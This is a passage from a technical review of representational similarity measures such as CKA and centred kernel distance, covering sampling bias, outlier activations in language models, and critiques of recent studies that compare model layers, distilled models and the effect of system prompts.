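| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, 10 nearest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, 100 nearest | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(They computed the Procrustes values on a smaller set of pairs, with only one family of vision networks.)

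The measure of shared neighbours is the fraction of each example's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the other. With n examples, its chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 examples. The chance level does not depend on network width, so calibration hardly changes the trend.

The similarity measured by CKA remained after calibration, with all 204 pairs scoring significantly higher than shuffled data on both global and local measures. The increase with capability mostly disappeared, though linear CKA still had a correlation of 0.45. This correlation measures how consistently the score rises, not how steeply. The result for debiased CKA suggests that correcting individual pairs of layers is not enough, perhaps because searching for the best pair adds its own trend.

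RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the networks increasingly match in which examples are neighbours but not in how far apart those examples are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of language and video networks gave a similar result. The share of common neighbours rose with the size of the language network, but only for the two largest video networks, and calibrated CKA showed no trend.

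Networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours, so the Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one and compatible with it. The study therefore removes much of the support for global convergence but does not rule it out.

### Recording too few neurons

A recording from a brain area may contain a few dozen neurons out of millions. Kang and colleagues studied how this small sample affects the similarity between a recording and an artificial network whose neurons are all available. They modeled the recorded activity as X = X̃R, where X̃ contains the whole population's responses to a fixed set of P stimuli and R is a random matrix that mixes them into N recorded neurons.

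Such sampling distorts the eigenvalues. For instance, if N is smaller than P, at least P − N of the recording's eigenvalues are zero, even if the population's are not. Sampling also rotates the principal components away from the population's. The largest components usually remain recognisable, but each smaller one becomes a mixture of many population components. Kang and colleagues call this mixing delocalisation and identify it as the main reason for the lower scores.

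Whether a recording retains a population component depends on the component's eigenvalue and on P/N, the ratio of stimuli to neurons. Suppose one population eigenvalue is larger than the rest, which all equal 1. In the standard theory for large samples, the recording retains that component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √(P/N), which is 3 for 400 stimuli and 100 neurons. With an eigenvalue of 10, the squared cosine between the recorded and population components would be about 0.66. Below the threshold, it falls to about 1/P, as for a random pattern.

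The formula for CKA shows the size of the effect. The recording's Gram matrix equals the population's on average, so the numerator is correct on average. The sampling errors, however, make the recording's Gram matrix longer and increase the denominator. We calculate that

measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √(1 + (1 + participation ratio)/N)

where the participation ratio is that of the population.

| Recorded neurons | Measured CKA if the true value is 1 |
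|---|---|
| 20 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The table assumes a participation ratio of 25. Calibrating with shuffled examples does not correct this loss, because it only changes which score counts as zero. Xiong and colleagues criticize such baselines similarly.

Kang and colleagues propose a correction that estimates the population's components as well as its eigenvalues. They assume that the population eigenvalues follow a power law, 1/i^(1+δ), and choose the δ that best explains the eigenvalues in the recording. Random matrix theory then gives a table Q, which contains the expected squared cosine between each component of the recording and each component of the population. If M contains the squared cosines between the recording and the network, and M̃ those between the population and the network, then on average

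M = QM̃

Solving this directly for M̃ rarely works, because Q has no inverse unless there are far more neurons than stimuli. Kang and colleagues instead look for the M̃ with entries between 0 and 1 that brings QM̃ closest to M. This recovers only the first few components, but they usually determine most of the CKA score.

They tested the correction on artificial data from two identical populations, whose true CKA is 1. With about 20 neurons, the measured score was much lower, while the corrected score was close to 1. They also applied it to recordings from V2, an area of the visual cortex, using only 20 of the 103 available neurons. The corrected similarity to various artificial networks was consistently higher than the measured one. This test is weaker because the true similarity is unknown, so the higher score is not necessarily more accurate.

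Sampling can change which network looks most similar to the brain. In a simulation with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, one network matched the brain's first three components and another matched the next three. The second network had the higher true similarity, but delocalisation affected its components more, so the first network appeared more similar.

This simulation used SVCCA with ten components, but we would not expect the same systematic reversal with CKA. When we compare several complete networks with one recording, the recording contributes the same factor to every denominator, and each numerator is correct on average. The scores should therefore all fall by the same factor, although chance could still change their order in a single recording.

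The correction assumes that the population's spectrum follows the power law and that averaging over repeated trials has removed most of the noise in the responses. A population with a different spectrum would need a different starting assumption.

### Replacing the ratio with a distance

Xiong and colleagues avoid the ratio in CKA altogether by measuring the distance between two centred Gram matrices instead of the angle between them. They call this the centred kernel distance (CKD). Its square is

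CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

where K and L are the Gram matrices divided by the number of neurons in each layer. The measure itself is not new, since Harvey and colleagues had studied it under another name. The new results concern its accuracy when both the inputs and the neurons are random samples.

Each HSIC term has an unbiased estimator, so their sum has one too. The estimator of the sum leaves out every product that pairs an input with itself and, in the first two terms, every product that pairs a neuron with itself. Pairing inputs with themselves raises the CKA score of unrelated layers, while pairing neurons with themselves lowers CKA by inflating the denominator.

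Xiong and colleagues use a simple example to prove that CKA has no such estimator. All neurons in one system respond with the same pattern, a. In the other system, a fraction q of the neurons respond with a and the rest with an unrelated pattern, b. The true score is

CKA = q/√(q² + (1 − q)²)

If we record N neurons from the second system, the number with pattern a follows a binomial distribution with probability q, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in q. Each HSIC term is also a polynomial in q, but CKA is not, because its formula includes a square root and a division. So no estimator of CKA can be correct on average for every q. When q is one half, the true CKA is 0.71, but even with unlimited inputs, the ordinary estimate averages 0.50 if we record one neuron and 0.60 if we record two.

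The variance of the CKD² estimator also has a simple bound. For M inputs and N_X and N_Y recorded neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. Then

variance ≤ C × (CKD² × ε + ε²)

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. Doubling the numbers of inputs and neurons at least halves the bound, and the bound becomes tighter as the two systems become more similar. The same theory does not apply to CKA, because CKA is not an average over small groups of inputs and neurons. Its error also depends on how errors in the numerator and the denominator combine.

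The bound shrinks at the same rate however complex the inputs are. This is unusual, because estimating even one neuron's response to all possible inputs becomes much harder as the inputs gain dimensions. If the inputs have ten dimensions and the response is only mildly smooth, halving the squared error of that estimate can take 64 times as many inputs.

The bound is useful for planning experiments. With 1,000 images and ten neurons from each system, ε is 0.201, but with 100 images and 100 neurons it is 0.03. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend recording about as many neurons as inputs, if costs allow. In their tests on random networks, image networks and recordings from two monkeys, the variance followed the predicted pattern.

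The bound does not give usable error bars, because the constant in the proof includes a factor of 65,536 that Xiong and colleagues did not try to reduce. They suggest estimating the variance by resampling both inputs and neurons, but this is unreliable when the distance is close to 0, where a shuffling test is more suitable.

If trial-to-trial noise is independent across neurons, one presentation of each stimulus is enough for an unbiased estimate. If neurons share noise, the estimate is biased, and recording more stimuli or neurons does not remove the bias. Presenting each stimulus twice does remove it, as long as the estimator never multiplies two neurons' responses from the same presentation.

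Unlike CKA, CKD depends on the overall scale of the activations. If we double all the activations in a layer, the CKD between the doubled and original layers is three times the length of the original Gram matrix. CKD also has no fixed maximum, so it is hard to compare across studies. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that it is better than other measures, and they list normalisation as a problem for future work. Like CKA, CKD weights components by their eigenvalues, so more reliable estimates do not make it more sensitive to small components.

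## Comparing the layers of large language models

In the middle layers of some language models, a single principal component explains at least 90% of the variance, while in other models it takes about 2,000. Where one component dominates, linear CKA mostly compares that component, so two layers may score high even if the rest of their activations differ.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

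A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes activations for each token at every layer. In many models, a few neurons, called outlier dimensions, have values far above the rest. Massive activations are extreme values that occur at only a few tokens, often the first token of a text.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) recorded the residual stream (the running total of the layers' outputs) in a range of language models at nouns, verbs and adjectives in English sentences. It then counted the principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance, as a measure of how widely the variance is spread.

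| Model | Neurons | Middle layer, 50% | Middle layer, 90% | Final layer, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1,925 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 611 |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 451 | 446 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 1,119 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 | 1,550 |

The models whose middle layers depend on one component also have the most extreme activations. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

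As with dominant images, very few tokens can produce a dominant component. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 8,000 for one token in 10,000 and 0 for all others, while 1,535 other neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 3. The extreme neuron accounts for only about a third of the total variance, but more than 99% of the sum of squared eigenvalues. If its activation were 8,000 for every token, centring would reduce its activations to 0, so it would have no effect.

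### What the spectra imply for a heatmap

Li and Subramani measured spectra, not CKA, but the decomposition implies that if two layers share their first principal component, and it explains at least 90% of the variance in each, their CKA is at least 0.987 regardless of the other components. We therefore expect a block of high CKA across the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, much like the blocks that dominant datapoints produce in image networks.

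This prediction assumes that the layers share their first component. The assumption is plausible because a large value in the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, but counting components does not test the assumption.

CKA between layers of different models can be misleadingly low, because a layer with one dominant principal component has a low CKA with any layer whose spectrum is nearly flat.

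The CKA scores for Llama and OLMo could depend on only a few components despite the models' large counts. For example, the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs 240 components to explain 50% of the variance, 727 for 70% and 2,051 for 90%. A spectrum can match all these counts whether its first component explains 10% of the variance or only 1%. If the rest of the variance is spread as evenly as the counts allow, the first component holds 93% of the sum of squared eigenvalues in the first case and about 8% in the second. We therefore need the eigenvalues themselves to tell how many components the scores depend on.

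### How the choice of token changes the spectrum

To compute CKA, researchers must decide what each row of the activation matrix represents. They may use every token, one token from each text, or an average over the tokens in each text. These choices can produce very different spectra for the same model.

If the rows include every token, the contrast between the first token of each text and all the others can become the largest component. Excluding the first token nearly eliminates the dominance of the first component in GPT-2, but not in Pythia-160M.

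If the rows contain only first tokens, centring removes any extreme value they all share. But in GPT-style models, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so if every text starts with the same marker, the first token's activations are the same for every text. The centred matrix is then zero, and CKA is undefined.

Using the last token avoids the first position, and its activations can depend on the whole text. But a similar problem arises in the embedding layer, which gives each token its initial activations before any information moves between tokens. If all prompts end with the same token, their last-token activations in that layer are identical.

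Averaging over a text dilutes massive activations more when the text is longer. Suppose the first token of every text has an activation of 3,000 in one neuron. This adds about 47 to the average for a text of 64 tokens, but only about 12 for a text of 256 tokens. The largest principal component may then mostly reflect text length, which any two models given the same texts would share. Using texts of equal length would remove this effect. These consequences follow from the arithmetic, but their size in a given model has to be measured.

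### Removing the neurons with the highest variance

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) delete outlier dimensions before computing CKA. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, they studied how errors introduced into Wikipedia passages change the activations of GPT-2. In each layer, they found the five neurons with the highest variance on the original text and removed them from the activations for both the original and the altered text.

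Removing neurons works well when the dominant component lies in a few of them. If it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, removing five leaves 95% of its variance. The result also depends on the individual neurons, so the corrected score can change when we rotate the activations, whereas ordinary CKA does not change. Because the ranking uses only the original text, a neuron that becomes extreme only in the altered text may not be removed. Removing principal components instead avoids the first two problems.

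Chan and colleagues altered the text in six ways. The table shows four of them, each applied to 30% of the text. Output divergence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the generated text changes. Prediction loss is higher when the model predicts the text less well. It was 3.9 for the original text.

| Change | Output divergence | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.2 |
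| Typing errors | 0.80 | 7.2 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.6 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.0 |

CKA with the original text was lowest for random characters and typing errors and stayed comparatively high for shuffled tokens. This ordering broadly matches the output divergence, but not the prediction loss, which was highest for random tokens. Part of the drop in CKA occurs because changing characters also changes how the model splits the text into tokens, so the same row can stand for different words in the two matrices.

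Another test compared random token replacements with replacements at the same positions chosen to make the model's predictions as bad as possible. The chosen tokens disrupted both the outputs and the internal representations more, so the two kinds of measurement agreed in this test.

### Comparing CKA with circuits in GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2

A circuit is a set of parts of a network that together carry out a task. Researchers test circuits by changing or replacing the activations of individual parts and measuring how the output changes. Unlike CKA, these tests give evidence of what the parts do. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) uses both CKA and circuit tests to compare GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate it. GPT-2 has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and DistilGPT-2 has six, which started as copies of every other layer of GPT-2.

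They averaged the activations over each of 1,000 short stories and computed debiased CKA, which corrects for the small sample. They paired layers by number or by relative depth.

| Position in DistilGPT-2 | CKA, same layer number | CKA, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Middle | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| Late | 0.314 | 0.790 |

They also gave both models two tasks with known circuits in GPT-2. In the names task, the model has to continue a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with the name Anna. In the years task, it has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41.

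GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time on names and 94.0% on years. DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time on years but only 35.2% on names, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random.

CKA and the circuit tests give the same correspondence between layers. Attention heads are parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 is an important part of the years circuit, and a head in layer 4 of DistilGPT-2 has almost the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945 between the two. Pairing layers by relative depth, which gives the higher CKA scores, also matches layer 4 with layer 9.

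They agree about the early layers too, where CKA is close to 1. Two heads in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 encode the starting year. Faumi and Sumanathilaka gave a model the wrong year, restored one of these heads to its normal activations, and measured how much of the correct behaviour returned. The normalised effects were 0.61 and 0.56 in GPT-2, and 0.52 and 0.47 for the corresponding heads in DistilGPT-2.

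CKA could not show which of the two tasks DistilGPT-2 would lose the ability to do, because both circuits depend on late layers of GPT-2 and CKA gives those layers a single score, 0.790. The stories also contained few, if any, prompts like those in the tasks, so computing CKA on the task prompts would be a fairer comparison.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched DistilGPT-2 for possible replacements for the GPT-2 heads that pick out the correct name. The best candidates had attention patterns with a CKA between 0.18 and 0.52, but unlike the GPT-2 heads, none attended more to the correct name. The candidate with the highest correlation, 0.78, had the lowest CKA.

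The study covers only two circuits and one pair of models. Part of the similarity could come from massive activations, because debiasing does not remove dominant components and the stories ranged from 64 to 256 tokens, which would dilute those activations by different amounts. The spectrum would show whether this is a concern.

### Does high CKA mean that models reason alike?

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models process questions in similar ways but reason about them differently. They gave 14 models 800 problems from four collections, covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they computed linear CKA from the activations at the last token of each problem, then averaged over the pairs.

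| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 correct) | 0.830 |
| Layers before the "decision" | 0.875 |
| Layers after the "decision" | 0.274 |
| Problems on which the pair gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Problems on which the pair gave the same answer | 0.906 |

The "decision" is the first layer at which a linear probe can predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Usama and Chang conclude that models are most alike where they fail, and that they share how they process the input but not how they compute an answer.

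The gap between hard and easy problems varies by type of problem. It was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for everyday situations and −0.122 in mathematics. These four gaps average 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all problems together. CKA scores do not add up across groups, but the difference suggests that the mix of problems affects the overall gap. For example, if the hard group contains two collections with very different formats, the contrast between them can form a large component that every model shares.

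Small samples can also inflate these scores, because they are ordinary CKA scores without debiasing. There were 201 hard and 224 easy problems, and the models have thousands of neurons per layer. Two unrelated layers with 4,096 neurons each and flat spectra would score about 0.95 on 201 examples. We cannot tell how large the bias was without the actual spectra or a comparison with shuffled problems. The score of 0.912 for the five problems that every model solved is almost meaningless, since unrelated layers can score close to 1 on five examples.

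The study also found that the models shared 64.5% of nearest neighbours on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones, while chance would give at most about 5%. The models therefore agree on which problems are close together, somewhat more so for hard problems, and bias alone does not explain their similarity.

Untrained models also had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612), and they shared more nearest neighbours. A network with random weights may produce similar activations for problems that contain the same words. So a high CKA between trained models is not, by itself, evidence that they have learned the same things.

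The drop after the decision point is large, with a gap of more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang recorded all activations before the models generated any text, so the drop is in later layers, not in later steps of written reasoning. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep" layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for the layers after the decision unless the two averages cover very different layers.

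Different spectra could also explain part of the drop. In the final layer of the instruction-trained versions, Li and Subramani needed 8 components to explain half the variance in Gemma-2-2B and 111 in OLMo-2-7B. When spectra differ this much, the highest possible CKA may be well below 1, even if the components match. Li and Subramani used different texts and tokens, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

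The embedding layer's CKA of 0.000 shows why the choice of token matters. Usama and Chang attribute it to the models' different vocabularies, but unrelated layers should average a CKA of at least 1/799, or about 0.001, on 800 problems. More likely, all the prompts ended with the same token, so the centred matrices were zero and the software returned 0 for an undefined score.

To test reasoning more directly, they trained a probe on one model to predict which problems it would solve, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probes used changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. But this information is about whether a model will be correct, not which answer it will give, so removing it could leave an answer unchanged even if the model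 found that answer using components it shares with other models.

We think the study supports the narrower conclusion that CKA did not follow agreement in answers. In 83 of the 91 pairs of models, CKA was higher on problems the two models answered differently than on problems they answered the same way. Even this comparison needs groups of problems of equal size, because CKA has a larger bias in smaller groups. To show that models share input processing but not reasoning, researchers would also need to compare problems within one collection and repeat the analysis without the largest principal components.

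### Why a score near 1 can hide a real change

CKA is insensitive to small changes for a reason that applies to any spectrum. Suppose a change E turns the centred activation matrix X into Y = X + E. Writing K for XXᵀ, the new Gram matrix is K + D, where

D = XEᵀ + EXᵀ + EEᵀ

We can split D into a multiple of K, αK, and a remainder P whose dot product with K is 0. CKA is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, so

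CKA = (1 + α)‖K‖ / √((1 + α)²‖K‖² + ‖P‖²) ≈ 1 − ‖P‖²/(2‖K‖²)

for small changes. For small E, the size of P is at most proportional to the size of E, so CKA falls with the square of the change. Halving the change makes the drop in CKA four times smaller.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, derive the same result by expanding the numerator and denominator of CKA, where the terms proportional to E are equal and cancel. They also show that, for small changes, CKA drops by at most about 2‖E‖²/‖K‖. Massive activations increase ‖K‖, which lowers this limit for a change of a given size.

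The simplest example is a layer with one component whose pattern over the examples rotates slightly.

| Size of change, relative to the activations | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9999 |
| 5% | 0.9975 |
| 10% | 0.990 |
| 20% | 0.960 |
| 40% | 0.846 |

This matters for the study's main finding, which is about system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Usama and Chang tested 20 system prompts on 17 models. For each of 100 questions, they computed CKA between each layer's activations with and without the system prompt, and counted a layer as affected if its average score was below 0.95.

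Prompts that gave the model a persona affected 50.3% of the layers, and prompts that prescribed a format affected 44.5%. Safety instructions affected only 7.3%, hardly more than the 4.9% affected by nearly empty prompts such as "You are an AI". Yet in the 14 smaller models, a linear probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer with at least 85% accuracy, compared with 21% by chance. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety instructions but do not restructure their computation in response.

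The two measurements differ too much to support that conclusion. The probe used the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, so it could detect a small change as long as its direction was consistent. CKA responds to the square of the change. Centring also removes any shift that is the same for all tokens of a question, however large. If a safety instruction moved every token equally in a direction that leads to refusal, the probe could detect the shift but CKA would stay at exactly 1.

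The threshold of 0.95 adds to the problem. When Usama and Chang compared halves of the data under identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. By these figures, 0.95 is about 16 standard deviations below the average (the paper gives 300). A layer scoring 0.98 would count as unaffected, even though its score is more than five standard deviations below the average. The questions were also general, covering facts, reasoning and writing, so there was little reason to expect a safety instruction to change the answers.

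Usama and Chang took activations from a run without the system prompt and substituted them in the five layers with the lowest CKA. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than doing the same in the five layers with the highest CKA. They used programming questions and measured how much of the output looked like code, so the test does not show whether layers with scores near 1 help a model follow safety instructions.

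Differences between the models may be partly due to their spectra. The share of affected layers can be compared with Li and Subramani's counts for four instruction-trained models or close relatives.

| Model | Components for 50% of variance, middle layer | Layers affected by system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 46.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 215 | 59.4% (Nemotron-Nano-8B, from the same family) |
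| OLMo-2-7B | 358 | 68.8% |

We would expect this order if a dominant component keeps CKA close to 1 in Qwen while other components change. But four models from two studies that used different texts are weak evidence. Recomputing the scores without the first component would test the idea directly.

### Checks to report with a CKA score

These cases support reporting a few additional numbers with any CKA score for a language model. These numbers can be computed from the activations already collected for the score.

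1. For each layer, report λ₁²/Σλ², the first component's share of the squared eigenvalues, and preferably the whole spectrum. The number of components that explain 90% of the variance is not enough. When the spectra of two layers differ, also report the highest CKA they allow, which is the cosine between their lists of eigenvalues.
2. Report the squared cosine between the two first components, and look at the tokens or texts with the largest values on them. This shows whether the shared pattern reflects meaning, text length, format or a few massive activations. If the first two eigenvalues are nearly equal, it is better to examine those two components together.
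3. Recompute CKA after removing the first component from both layers, then the first two, the first five and so on, and state how much variance each step removes. A score that falls sharply after one step depends mainly on that component. A score that stays high reflects agreement among the smaller components as well.

The description of the data should state which tokens the rows represent, whether they include the first token, and whether the texts differ in length. Scores for different groups of examples should be computed on groups of equal size and reported with a baseline from shuffled examples.

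Reporting the angle whose cosine is the CKA score helps when changes are small, because the angle grows in proportion to the change. CKA scores of 0.9975 and 0.990 look almost the same, but the angles are about 4 and 8 degrees. Centring removes any shift in the mean, so that shift needs to be measured separately, for example by its length relative to the typical length of a centred activation.
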